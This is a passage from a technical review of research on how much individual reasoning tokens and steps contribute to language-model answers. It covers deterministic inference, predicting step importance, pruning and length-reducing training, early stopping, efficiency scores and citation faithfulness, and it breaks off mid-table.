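A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The AI company Thinking Machines released such kernels in September 2025 and attributed most of the unpredictability of language models to changing server load (Willison, 2025). Matteson repeated the main experiment with batch-invariant kernels on ten problems, and all three passes gave identical estimates for all 395 tokens. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the disagreement in that setup. The estimates could still be inaccurate, because identical passes reproduce the same lucky or unlucky continuations.

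Speed has been the main obstacle to deterministic inference. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may explain why developers mostly used it for debugging and verification. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels and holds constant the few settings that the server would otherwise adjust to each batch. The results match exactly only if the model, the deployment and these settings stay the same.

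### Beyond small models and school mathematics

Matteson's models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the experiment covered one benchmark, one type of GPU and only tokens where the model was uncertain. The passes always ran in the same order. Without a second re-reading pass, the experiment could not measure how much re-reading varies by itself.

*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) found a similar effect in a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 difficult science questions. The model wrote three lines of reasoning and then merged them into an answer, always picking the most probable token. Re-reading the text before the merge changed 166 of the 200 continuations and 49 of the answers. The number of correct answers rose only from 93 to 95, because 11 wrong answers became right and 9 right answers became wrong.

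Repeating either procedure always gave exactly the same result. A replica floor of zero therefore shows that a measurement is repeatable, but not that re-reading restored the original state. Lorup also swapped the complete KV caches of the two versions, and the cache determined the continuation in all 24 cases tested. With FP32, a more precise 32-bit number format, re-reading changed none of the 200 continuations.

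Lorup's results are also a reason to check batch-invariant kernels before relying on them. Lorup ran a small test of the same batch-invariant mode that Matteson had used, on a newer version of the software and a different GPU. Processing a prompt in a pair instead of alone changed the output for 3 of 10 prompts.

Replay noise would be more serious if it consistently pushed results in one direction, because averaging more samples generally can't remove a systematic shift (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026). In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) argue that such a shift exists because, in eight of nine settings across three models, accuracy on GSM8K was higher with a KV cache than without one. But this is weak evidence, since every accuracy was between 1 and 7%, partly because the 128-token limit cut off some answers. Neither Matteson nor Lorup found a clear shift in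 the average.

### What a measurement should report

To judge how much of an effect is noise, a reader needs the number of rollouts per point, the standard error of each difference, and the number of steps tested, including those that showed no effect. If a study singles out particular steps, it should also state the smallest effect that counts and how often the same steps are selected on fresh rollouts. Matteson recommends fixing the number of continuations, the sampling temperature, the grading and the choice of tokens in advance, because the disagreement rate depends on all of them.

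The report should also explain how the experiment restored the model's state, because a server may reuse the original cache when the researcher believes it is re-reading the text. It should also list the number format, GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, even without random sampling. A replica floor takes only one extra pass, and Matteson's project cost less than $10 in computing time. Where the original cache is available, comparing it with re-reading checks for the failure that Lorup found.

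A report should state which sources of noise its error bars cover. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from having one set of questions instead of another. Sampling more answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Wang estimates that two models tested on the 164 problems of HumanEval must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging many answers to each question lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

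The same distinction applies to reasoning steps. Bogdan and colleagues found that plans matter more than calculations, but they used only ten problems. Another thousand rollouts per sentence would not show how much this result varies from problem to problem.

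## Can the value of reasoning be predicted without resampling?

Measuring the value of every step in one long trace takes thousands of continuations, far too many for a system that has to decide while the model is still writing. A predictor would instead use the text of a step, the model's internal activations, or the probabilities of its tokens, which take much less computation. Researchers tried all three in 2026, though they didn't all predict the same quantity.

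### Judging steps by their text

Du and colleagues tested whether two kinds of language model, a judge and a critic, can identify the consequential steps in a response. A step's advantage is the change it makes to the probability of the final answer, and a step is consequential if that change is larger than 0.1 in either direction. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and rates the step's advantage from −1 to 1. The critic is a similar model that they fine-tuned on measured values. It predicts the probability of the final answer after each step, and its estimate of a step's advantage is the change from the previous prediction.

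Only about 2% of steps are consequential, so calling every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore measure the area under the precision-recall curve. They rank all steps by predicted importance and go down the list. Precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. The area is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

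The labels come from a limited number of rollouts, so some are wrong and even a perfect predictor would score below 1. To estimate a realistic ceiling, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half and used the advantages measured in one half to predict the labels from the other. A predictor given the true advantages could exceed this estimate, because advantages measured from half of the rollouts are noisy too.

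| | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Area, critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Area, ceiling | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps, critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps, ceiling | 61–62% | 72% |

The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, reached an area of only 0.065 across all responses. Judges did even worse, no better than chance at any size, when they estimated the probability of the final answer and a program did the subtraction. This is probably because the errors in two separate estimates are much larger than the difference between them.

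For incorrect responses, the critics' most confident choices were nearly as reliable as the ceiling. But the step that states a wrong answer is often consequential and easy to recognize, and Du and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the gap between the two columns. When they changed the outcome to the probability of a correct answer, the critics did at least as well relative to chance on correct responses as on incorrect ones.

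Both kinds of reader also had the correct answer. A system monitoring a live response would not have it, so it couldn't tell whether to expect the reliability in the first column or the second. Long reasoning traces are even harder. With thinking mode on, the critics reached areas of 0.037 to 0.066, against a ceiling of about 0.3.

### Reading the model's activations

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* defines important steps differently, as those that remain after pruning. The pruning starts with a correct trace and keeps the shortest opening part from which the model answers correctly at least four times out of five. It then removes steps from that part as long as the rest still supports the answer and still resembles text the model might write.

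They remove steps as a group because, when only one step is changed, the model can usually recover what it needs from the others. They tried deleting a single step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these meaningfully changed how often the model answered correctly.

The order of removal affects how small the final set becomes. Averaged over five models and two datasets, the set contained 25% of the steps when gradients determined the order, 28% when the order was random, and 37% when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them. Gemini's ranking left a larger set than random order did for every model and dataset. Random order left only a slightly larger set than gradient order, but the search took much longer.

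The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the activations of one step and predicts whether the step is important or removable. It was right about 80 to 84% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini read the whole trace and was right at most 60% of the time. The probe uses no information from later steps, so in principle it could run while the model writes.

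The reported accuracy is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from any round of training and the test leaves out steps of intermediate importance. The test is also balanced, which makes rare steps look easier to find than they are. Suppose a probe classifies 80% of both kinds of step correctly, but only 2% of steps are consequential, as in Du and colleagues' data. Of 1,000 steps, it would flag 16 of the 20 consequential ones and 196 of the others, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. The probe's 80% is therefore compatible with the critics' low areas under the curve, even if we ignore that they predict different things.

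The paper's conclusion that activations contain information about importance that the text lacks can't be literally true, because anyone with the model's weights can recompute the activations from the text. The information also isn't specific to the model that wrote the trace. In the paper's experiments, probes worked about as well on the activations of a different model reading it.

The comparison with Gemini also mixes the effect of access to activations with the effect of training, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled steps while Gemini was only prompted. ModernBERT, a small text model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same labels, gives a fairer comparison. It still did worse than the probe, so a reasoning model's activations do seem to be a convenient source of the signal. But training matters too, as the difference between Du and colleagues' judges and critics shows.

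### Necessity and sufficiency of single tokens

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, use activations to score single tokens without training a probe. Their method, MIST, is based on two interventions on a token's hidden states:

necessity = log p(answer | full trace) − log p(answer | full trace with the token's states set to zero)

sufficiency = log p(answer | no trace, with the token's state inserted) − log p(answer | no trace)

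The first resembles a leave-one-out effect. The second measures how much the token's state helps when the model has only the question.

Sufficiency and necessity can disagree completely. On the simplified scale used earlier for passages, two redundant tokens each have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, while two complementary tokens each have a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1. When there are only two units, the Shapley value of each is the average of its sufficiency and necessity. On 100 mathematics solutions, the sufficiency and necessity rankings were practically unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

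MIST combines necessity and sufficiency with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With half of the tokens kept, a Llama model trained on the pruned traces solved 45.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 37.5% when sufficiency alone determined which tokens to keep. Using necessity alone lowered accuracy by up to 3.4 percentage points.

Measuring both effects exactly would take separate runs for every token. MIST instead multiplies gradients by activations, which gives approximate scores for the whole trace from two backward passes. It therefore has the same weakness as other gradient methods when the full trace makes the answer almost certain.

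MIST also scores a token by its hidden state but keeps only the token itself. The hidden state contains information from the preceding text, so the state at an equals sign may already hold the result of the calculation. MIST may give the equals sign a high score for this reason, but the model has to compute a new state from the text that remains after pruning. If the numbers before the sign have been removed, the new state won't contain the information that led to the high score.

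When MIST pruned half of the tokens from solutions to school mathematics problems, it kept 75% of the numbers, compared with 33% for scoring by perplexity and 22% for a method based on attention.

### Confidence and the word "Wait"

Log probabilities take even less work than activations because the model produces them as it writes. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, normalize them within each response:

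normalized log probability = (token's log probability − mean for the response) / standard deviation for the response

A positive score means that the token was more predictable than average for that response. TokenProbe is the share of tokens with a positive score. If five tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.10, their scores would be 0.54, 0.49, 0.43, 0.53 and −2.00, and TokenProbe would be 0.8. The one improbable token pulls the mean down so far that the other four are above it. This is why TokenProbe is typically between 0.7 and 0.85.

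Zeng and colleagues interpret positive scores as a sign of core reasoning and negative scores as a sign of redundancy. They illustrate this with four uses of "Wait" in one trace:

| Position of "Wait" | Normalized log probability | What followed, in Zeng and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Token 54 | +0.47 | The model found that it had misread the problem |
| Token 103 | +0.22 | A mild self-correction |
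| Token 575 | −3.87 | Confusion and hesitation |
| Token 1,273 | −4.13 | About 700 tokens spent questioning a step it had already confirmed |

The example shows that the same word can help in one place and waste tokens in another, so a rule that deletes every "Wait" would be a mistake. But the example is poor evidence that log probability distinguishes the two cases, because it includes only four tokens, their usefulness was judged by reading the trace, and the two useful tokens are also the two earliest. Resampling from just before and just after each "Wait" would show whether it changed the answer.

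The pattern is clearer across whole responses. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the quarter of responses with the lowest TokenProbe averaged 10,555 tokens, and 61.5% of them were correct. The quarter with the highest averaged 4,524 tokens, and 92.9% were correct. Easy problems alone would produce this pattern, because a model answers them briefly, confidently and correctly. But when Zeng and colleagues compared responses to the same problem and controlled for length, average confidence and repetition, responses with higher TokenProbe were still more likely to be correct. TokenProbe is therefore a plausible signal of whether a response is going well, but not necessarily of the value of a token within it.

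### Does confidence measure causal value?

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that the value of reasoning can be predicted without resampling. The size of a token's advantage can't exceed one minus its probability, so the tokens a model is most confident in can't be turning points, although they may still be necessary. An improbable token may be a useless detour or the idea that solves the problem, so low confidence doesn't imply low value either.

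Zeng and colleagues ran a causal test in which they removed a fifth of the tokens from finished traces, choosing high-scoring, low-scoring or random stretches, and had the model answer again. On MATH, removing high-scoring stretches reduced correctness by 2.6%, random ones by 1.1% and low-scoring ones by 0.8%. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were 1.8%, 0.7% and 0.5%. The order was similar when they blocked attention to the same tokens.

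The order fits their claim, but the effects are tiny. A model that can lose a fifth of its trace with so little damage is probably finding the answer, or most of the work, in the rest. Like other deletions from finished traces, the test also gives little evidence about which tokens led the model to the answer.

The relationship between confidence and quality can reverse. After Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on filtered traces, some models got stuck repeating themselves. Repeated text is easy to predict, so wrong answers had higher TokenProbe than before. The researchers advise rechecking the relationship whenever the training changes.

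Research on training points towards the uncertain tokens instead. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measured the entropy at each position, which is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens, and updated Qwen3 models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, this worked better than using all tokens. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and concludes that they drive most of the gains.

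This result is partly arithmetic, because training can hardly raise the probability of a token that already has 99%, so confident tokens contribute little to the updates. The finding shows where the model has something to learn, but it doesn't show that the other 80% of the tokens could be left out of the text.

Still, the two approaches interpret uncertainty differently. About 23% of the 4-billion-parameter model's tokens had below-average log probability, and many of them are probably at forks. TokenProbe treats such tokens as candidates for removal, while *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* trains only on them. Du and colleagues' measurements support the second view, since in correct responses, expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often consequential. Zeng and colleagues themselves acknowledge that useful self-corrections can have low scores. Confidence is better understood as a measure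 of how settled the model was at that point than as a measure of the token's value.

### Training on shortened traces

Deleting tokens from a finished trace doesn't save any of the computation used to generate them, because the model has already written them. It can save memory if the model has to read the trace again, as shortening a prompt does. To make future traces shorter, a developer has to train the model to write less, for example on pruned traces.

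Zhao and colleagues did this with the models' own traces. They kept the traces with correct answers, pruned them to between 50 and 90% of their tokens, and fine-tuned the models on the pruned traces. The next table averages over these pruning levels. TokenSkip is an earlier method that uses LLMLingua-2's classifier to choose which tokens to keep. The accuracy changes are labelled as relative in the paper's table but as percentage points in its text, so their exact scale is unclear.

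| Model and test | MIST, accuracy | MIST, tokens saved | TokenSkip, accuracy | TokenSkip, tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | −2.4 | 21.3% | −4.3 | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −1.3 | 13.4% | −2.1 | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | +5.3 | 9.3% | −4.1 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | +1.2 | 10.6% | −2.3 | 13.8% |

Choosing tokens by perplexity or attention saved similar amounts but often reduced accuracy far more. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy fell by 29.2 points with perplexity and by 45.2 points with H2O's attention totals. The savings are modest, since the models learned to write only 9 to 21% less even though the pruned traces were 30% shorter on average.

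Zeng and colleagues tried the same approach with much heavier pruning, and accuracy fell by 33 to 51 percentage points. They used log probabilities to filter traces generated by other models, keeping 29 to 38% of the text on average, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on what remained. They attribute the drop to the filter removing self-corrections and leaving gaps, so that the models learned to imitate conclusions without the information that had led to them.

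Some of that loss may come from the test's token limit. The fine-tuned models were limited to 8,192 tokens, whereas the original 4-billion-parameter model averaged 8,728 tokens in the baseline, so its limit must have been higher. Comparing them with the original models' scores under the tighter limit would still leave a loss of at least 18 points. One of the two training sets was also poor, with stock openings in 71% of its traces. The contrast with MIST doesn't show that activations are a better signal than log probabilities, because the amount of pruning and the origin and length of the traces also differed.

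### Training a model to write less

The alternative is to let the model write complete traces and reward it for being concise. Zeng and colleagues build on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each problem and compares their rewards. In standard GRPO, every token in a response gets the same credit. A separate penalty, the KL term, keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

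Their version works as follows:

1. A program adds up the normalized log probabilities in short windows, typically of ten tokens, and marks the highest-scoring windows as core. All other tokens count as redundant.
2. It sets a length limit based on the amount of core text and tightens the limit during training.
3. If a correct response exceeds the limit, one variant removes the KL penalty from its redundant tokens and pushes their probabilities down. The other variant lowers the redundant tokens' credit instead, and gives core tokens a bonus whatever the length of the response.
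4. Incorrect responses get the standard treatment, so that the method does not reward confident mistakes.

The figures below are average accuracies and token counts on four mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

| Model | Before training | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 tokens | 42.3%, 2,023 tokens | 36.3%, 1,806 tokens |
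| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 59.6%, 4,741 tokens | 56.1%, 1,698 tokens | 55.9%, 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen 4B | 62.4%, 6,132 tokens | 61.0%, 1,886 tokens | 62.3%, 2,026 tokens |
| Phi reasoning 4B | 59.6%, 5,515 tokens | 62.0%, 2,919 tokens | 62.6%, 2,992 tokens |
| Qwen 8B | 61.9%, 6,252 tokens | 62.7%, 1,476 tokens | 68.3%, 2,313 tokens |

For Qwen 4B, the first variant used 69% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Responses were also shorter in law, science and general knowledge, where the average length fell from 4,401 tokens to 935 and accuracy rose from 59.6% to 60.6%.

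The token limit makes training look more effective on mathematics than it is, because it cut off many of the original models' responses. A higher limit would probably help the trained Qwen 4B little, since its responses are so short. A fairer description is that training reduced token use by almost four fifths and lowered accuracy from 77.1%, the original model's score with the higher limit, to 61%. The loss is concentrated on the hardest problems. On AIME 2025, the original model scored 60.0% when it had enough tokens, and the trained model scored 33.3%. A developer with a strict token budget would still prefer the trained model.

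It is also unclear how much log probabilities contribute to these savings. Standard GRPO brought Qwen 0.6B to the same 42.3% but used 4,461 tokens, more than twice as many as the first variant. But standard GRPO has no length penalty, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of choosing the right tokens. A run with the same penalty and randomly chosen core tokens would separate them. The rise in TokenProbe during training doesn't show that log probabilities help either, because the method directly rewards or protects confident tokens.

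Compressing responses further can destroy the model's ability to reason. In two runs, response lengths suddenly jumped to the maximum, accuracy fell to zero and the models repeated themselves endlessly. Zeng and colleagues put the limit at about 1.6-fold compression. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which DeepScaleR, one of the same two models, shortened its responses 2.8-fold. The threshold probably depends on the model and the problems, as they also suggest.

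### Stopping early

Early stopping ends the trace once further reasoning seems unnecessary, without changing the model. It requires predicting only whether continuing would improve the answer, rather than estimating the value of each step.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the shortest opening part of a reasoning trace that was enough to reach the correct answer averaged between 34 and 64% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. An ideal stopping rule could therefore have skipped about one to two thirds of the steps. But the researchers found these stopping points by checking against the known answer, and they studied only traces that ended correctly. A deployed system has no known answer to check against and can't limit itself to traces that will end correctly.

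The usual substitute for resampling is the model's confidence in its current answer. Even if resampling took no compute, it would give the wrong signal here, because rollouts include further reasoning and the system needs an estimate of how well the model would answer immediately.

DEER, a method from 2025, interrupts the reasoning trace at natural breaks, has the model produce a trial answer, and stops if the model is confident in it. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison on Qwen 0.6B, DEER reduced the average response from 5,890 tokens to 1,891, but accuracy fell from 40.7% to 16.0%. DEER solved 4 of 30 AIME problems but none of the 83 on AMC, an easier competition, and none of the 675 on OlympiadBench. A fault in the setup or in how the test extracted answers seems more likely than a real failure on every AMC and OlympiadBench problem, so the result is weak evidence against early stopping.

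A fixed limit is simpler but treats all problems alike. Zeng and colleagues took complete responses from six large models and counted every response above a given length as wrong. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 38.5% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but only from 91.4% to 73.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which writes much shorter traces. These losses are upper bounds, because a model stopped at the limit could sometimes have given the right answer if asked.

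## What do coarse estimates miss, and when is finer measurement worth its cost?

A rule for stopping early depends on what the next few hundred tokens would add, but most published figures are averages over whole responses and many questions. Zeng and colleagues ran the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and average response length from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens. That is an average of 6,785 extra tokens per response for a gain of 24.1 percentage points, or about 281 tokens per point.

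The figure that Zeng and colleagues call a marginal cost is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show how much the next token would help. The first thousand tokens may have produced most of the gain. The figure also averages over questions, including the half or so that the model solved without thinking, where extra tokens couldn't raise accuracy.

### Average and marginal cost

Accuracy usually rises with the amount of reasoning and then levels off. According to *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026), it levels off quickly on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, while competition problems need far more tokens. A simple curve of this shape is

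gain after r extra tokens = A(1 − e^(−br))

where A is the most that reasoning can add and b sets how quickly the gain arrives. The next table compares two invented curves that both gain 24.1 points from 6,785 extra tokens.

| | Levels off early | Levels off late |
|---|---|---|
| Most that reasoning can add (A) | 24.1 points | 42.1 points |
| 1/b | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Average cost of a point over 6,785 tokens | 281 tokens | 281 tokens |
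| Cost of a point at the start | 41 tokens | 190 tokens |
| Cost of a point after 6,785 tokens | About 37,000 tokens | About 440 tokens |
| Best number of extra tokens if a point is worth 1,000 tokens | About 3,200 | About 13,300 |

Based on the average, an operator willing to use 1,000 tokens to gain a point would correctly turn thinking on in both cases. But the first model should stop after less than half of the 6,785 tokens, and the second should write about twice as many.

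Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, state the condition that determines the best length. They define the utility of spending n tokens on a question as

U(n) = P(correct with n tokens) − λ · C(n)

where C(n) is the cost of the tokens and λ sets how much that cost matters. More tokens are worthwhile as long as they raise the probability of a correct answer by more than λ times their cost. The model should stop when the two are equal.

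This rule assumes that returns diminish steadily. If a calculation takes 500 tokens and improves the answer only once it is finished, a system that checks for progress every 100 tokens will detect none and stop too soon.

The CODA method estimates how easy each question is instead of measuring the marginal gain directly. During training, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and a higher share of correct ones indicates an easier question. Longer correct responses earn a smaller reward if more than 75% of the 16 are correct, and a larger one if fewer than 25% are. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length. When Wu and colleagues also rewarded long wrong answers, responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate.

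With an 8-billion-parameter model, CODA cut the average GSM8K response from 825 tokens under standard GRPO to 311, and accuracy stayed at 92.5%. On AIME 2025, it cut the average only from 7,389 tokens to 7,275, while accuracy rose from 22.1% to 22.9%. An earlier method that penalizes length cut the AIME responses to 5,950 tokens, but accuracy fell to 18.8%.

One number per question is enough to save many tokens on easy problems and keep them on hard ones. It is only a rough substitute for the marginal gain, because a model may need every token it writes on a question it always solves, and may gain nothing from writing more on one it always fails.

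### One score for a whole benchmark

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, propose an even coarser measure, the Token Economy Score:

score = accuracy gain in percentage points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

The Qwen model above would score 24.1 / 4.5, or about 5.4. Wani and colleagues treat a score above 1 as efficient, which they acknowledge is a convention. Across seven benchmarks, average scores were highest on AIME 2025, and they were also above 1 on programming and instruction following. They were low on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, probably because more thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

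The score for a whole setting may not show how much the last increase in effort achieved. In the next table, the "before" and "after" scores compare each setting with no reasoning, and the last column compares the two settings directly. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard expert questions.

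| Model and benchmark | Increase in effort | Change in accuracy | Score before | Score after | Score of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 points | 3.27 | 0.98 | −0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 points | 0.68 | 0.23 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | +2.4 points | 1.24 | 0.87 | 1.53 |

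In the first two rows, the score stays positive even though the last increase in effort did not improve accuracy. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.2 used about 3.3 times as many tokens as at medium effort and was slightly less accurate. The drops in accuracy may be noise, since 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about three questions.

The third row shows a problem with the score. The increase to maximum effort scores 1.53, higher than the 1.24 for all the reasoning before it, even though it gained only about a sixth as much per added token. The rounded scores imply that high effort added roughly 20 times the baseline's tokens for about 26 points, and that maximum effort added roughly another 12 times the baseline's tokens for 2.4 points.

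The score is misleading here because it divides by a ratio of token counts instead of by the number of tokens added. For the same gain in accuracy, going from 100 tokens to 500 scores the same as going from 10,000 to 50,000. A developer choosing an effort level should divide the change in accuracy between neighbouring levels by the number of extra tokens, ideally measured on their own questions. Wani and colleagues also note that their token counts are averages over each benchmark, which a few extremely long responses can distort.

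### A few tokens take most of the computation

The computation needed per token also varies within a response. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) took correct responses from a 72-billion-parameter model and looked for the smallest model that would have chosen each token, given the response up to that point. On three mathematics and programming benchmarks, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reproduced 92 to 95% of the tokens. Across three sets of models, the tenth of tokens that needed the most computation accounted for 64 to 80% of the estimated total. These shares depend partly on the researchers' assumption that a token no model reproduced needs twice the largest model's computation.

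The results measure how hard a token is to predict, not its marginal value. Agreement on single tokens also doesn't guarantee good longer passages. Accuracy fell by only 0.09 points when the smallest model wrote one token and the large model continued, but by 9.4 points when the smallest model wrote 64 tokens in a row.

To see how much time such detailed information could save, the researchers let a system use the small model only at positions where it agreed with the large one. On MATH-500, the projected time per response was 5.12 seconds, compared with 7.59 seconds for the best system that relied on the small model's confidence, and accuracy was slightly higher. But finding those positions required the large model's complete response to the same problem. A perfect fine-grained signal would therefore save this much time only if obtaining it took no computation.

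### Answers from memory with citations attached

Systems that answer from retrieved passages often cite them, and a reader may assume that a cited passage produced the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test this by value substitution:

1. They find a number, typically a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
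3. The model answers again. If it gives the false value, it relied on the passages. If it repeats the original value, it answered from memory.

In one case, passages were edited to give 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, but a 7-billion-parameter model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the passages. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, these claims had citations about as often as the others.

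The rates depend on how far the false value is from the truth. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when it moved by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. The test therefore partly measures the sensible rejection of implausible dates. It also creates a conflict that is rare in ordinary retrieval. When the model's memory and the passage agree, there may be no single source to identify, because either may be enough for the answer, as with two redundant passages.

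Abbas and colleagues then looked for a signal that could identify these claims without generating a new answer. The table gives mean detection scores for the main groups of methods. A score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the method examines | Mean detection score |
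|---|---|
| The disputed token, with and without all the passages | 0.79 |
| The whole sentence, with and without all the passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of individual passages on the sentence | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |

Looking at a single output token helped because only one of the dozen or so tokens in a sentence carries the disputed value. Dividing the context more finely did not help, since the methods in the first two rows remove all the passages together and both did at least as well as the methods that consider passages separately. Finer measurement is therefore useful only where it isolates the relevant difference.

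The single token's advantage is also less certain than the averages suggest. The smallest model had only six claims from memory, and excluding that model, the scores in the first two rows are 0.77 and 0.66 to 0.70. The improvement over a comparable sentence-level score was statistically significant for three of the six models. A real system wouldn't know which token to examine. When the detector had to check every number in an answer, its score for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

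Even with the disputed token known, the signal was too weak to act on if a missed claim and a false warning are equally bad. If missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false warning, warnings are worthwhile only when

share of warnings that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false warning is as bad as a missed claim, warnings reduce the total harm from errors only when more than half of them are correct, and no model did better than 45%. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false warning, more than 25% must be correct. Warnings would then have reduced the total harm by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but by at most about 7% for the others.

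The main problem is that the signal measures what the model can answer from memory rather than the information it used to answer, and higher resolution wouldn't solve that. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it gave the value in the edited passages when it was shown them.

### Granularity, speed and optimality

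Wu and Deng argue that a system serving requests can't simultaneously value every token separately, decide within a strict time limit, and have almost no decision regret, which is the loss from acting on estimated rather than true values. They state this as a principle that applies when token values are unknown in advance, measuring each one takes computation, the time limit allows only a few measurements, and the system has to choose which tokens to keep.

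In their proof sketch, B of the N tokens are valuable, scattered at random, and the rest are worthless. The system can keep B tokens and has time to test k.

1. A share B/N of all tokens is valuable, so the k tests find kB/N valuable tokens on average.
2. The system fills the remaining places with untested tokens. Each has a probability of B/N of being valuable, and there are at most B places, so they add at most B²/N.
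3. The expected number of valuable tokens that survive is therefore at most (k + B)B/N.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tokens are valuable and only 1,000 can be kept. If we test 100 tokens at random, we expect to find ten valuable ones. Keeping those ten and choosing the other 990 at random from the untested tokens keeps 109 valuable tokens on average, compared with 100 if we test none. Each test therefore adds only 0.09 of a valuable token on average, and we would need about 4,400 tests to keep half of the valuable tokens.

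The sketch is correct for this case, but it assumes that no easily computed signal correlates with value. Suppose a proxy that takes almost no computation marks 2,000 tokens as promising, including 800 of the 1,000 valuable ones. Keeping 1,000 of the marked tokens at random would retain 400 valuable tokens on average, without any tests. Testing 100 of the marked tokens first would raise this to 424, so each test would be more useful than in the sketch.

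Such proxies exist for some tasks. PeekKV's scores, for example, worked well on RULER even with a small cache.

Another assumption is that the valuable tokens are scattered. Suppose a text has 100 passages of 100 tokens each. If the valuable tokens fill 10 of the passages, testing each passage once finds all of them. If every passage contains ten valuable tokens, the same 100 tests give no reason to prefer one passage over another. A coarse estimate therefore loses little when value is concentrated in a few passages and a lot when every passage mixes valuable and worthless text.

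Wu and Deng name proxies and larger units as ways around the problem, so their argument leaves room for good fast systems, provided those systems can rely on regularities in the text. A proxy can also do well on average but fail on one kind of token. Wu and Deng expect attention to overvalue words that matter for local coherence and undervalue distant instructions and safety constraints. If the 200 valuable tokens that the proxy missed were all safety instructions, the system would delete them all. It therefore makes sense to use some of the tests to check tokens that the proxy rates as worthless.

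### When to refine a coarse estimate

Wu and Deng point out that measuring value is worthwhile only if it gains more than it costs, and they leave the best granularity as an open problem. Decision theory offers a general rule:

value of refining = expected net value if the decision waits for the finer measurement − expected net value of the best decision now

Refining is worthwhile if this difference, added up over all the decisions that the measurement will inform, exceeds the cost of measuring.

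Suppose keeping a passage in a prompt costs 1 cent per request. A coarse estimate gives a 40% chance that the passage adds 4 cents of value per request and a 60% chance that it adds nothing. Keeping it has an expected net value of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 cents, while cutting it has a net value of zero, so the best decision without further measurement is to keep it.

| Information | Best policy | Expected net value per request |
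|---|---|---|
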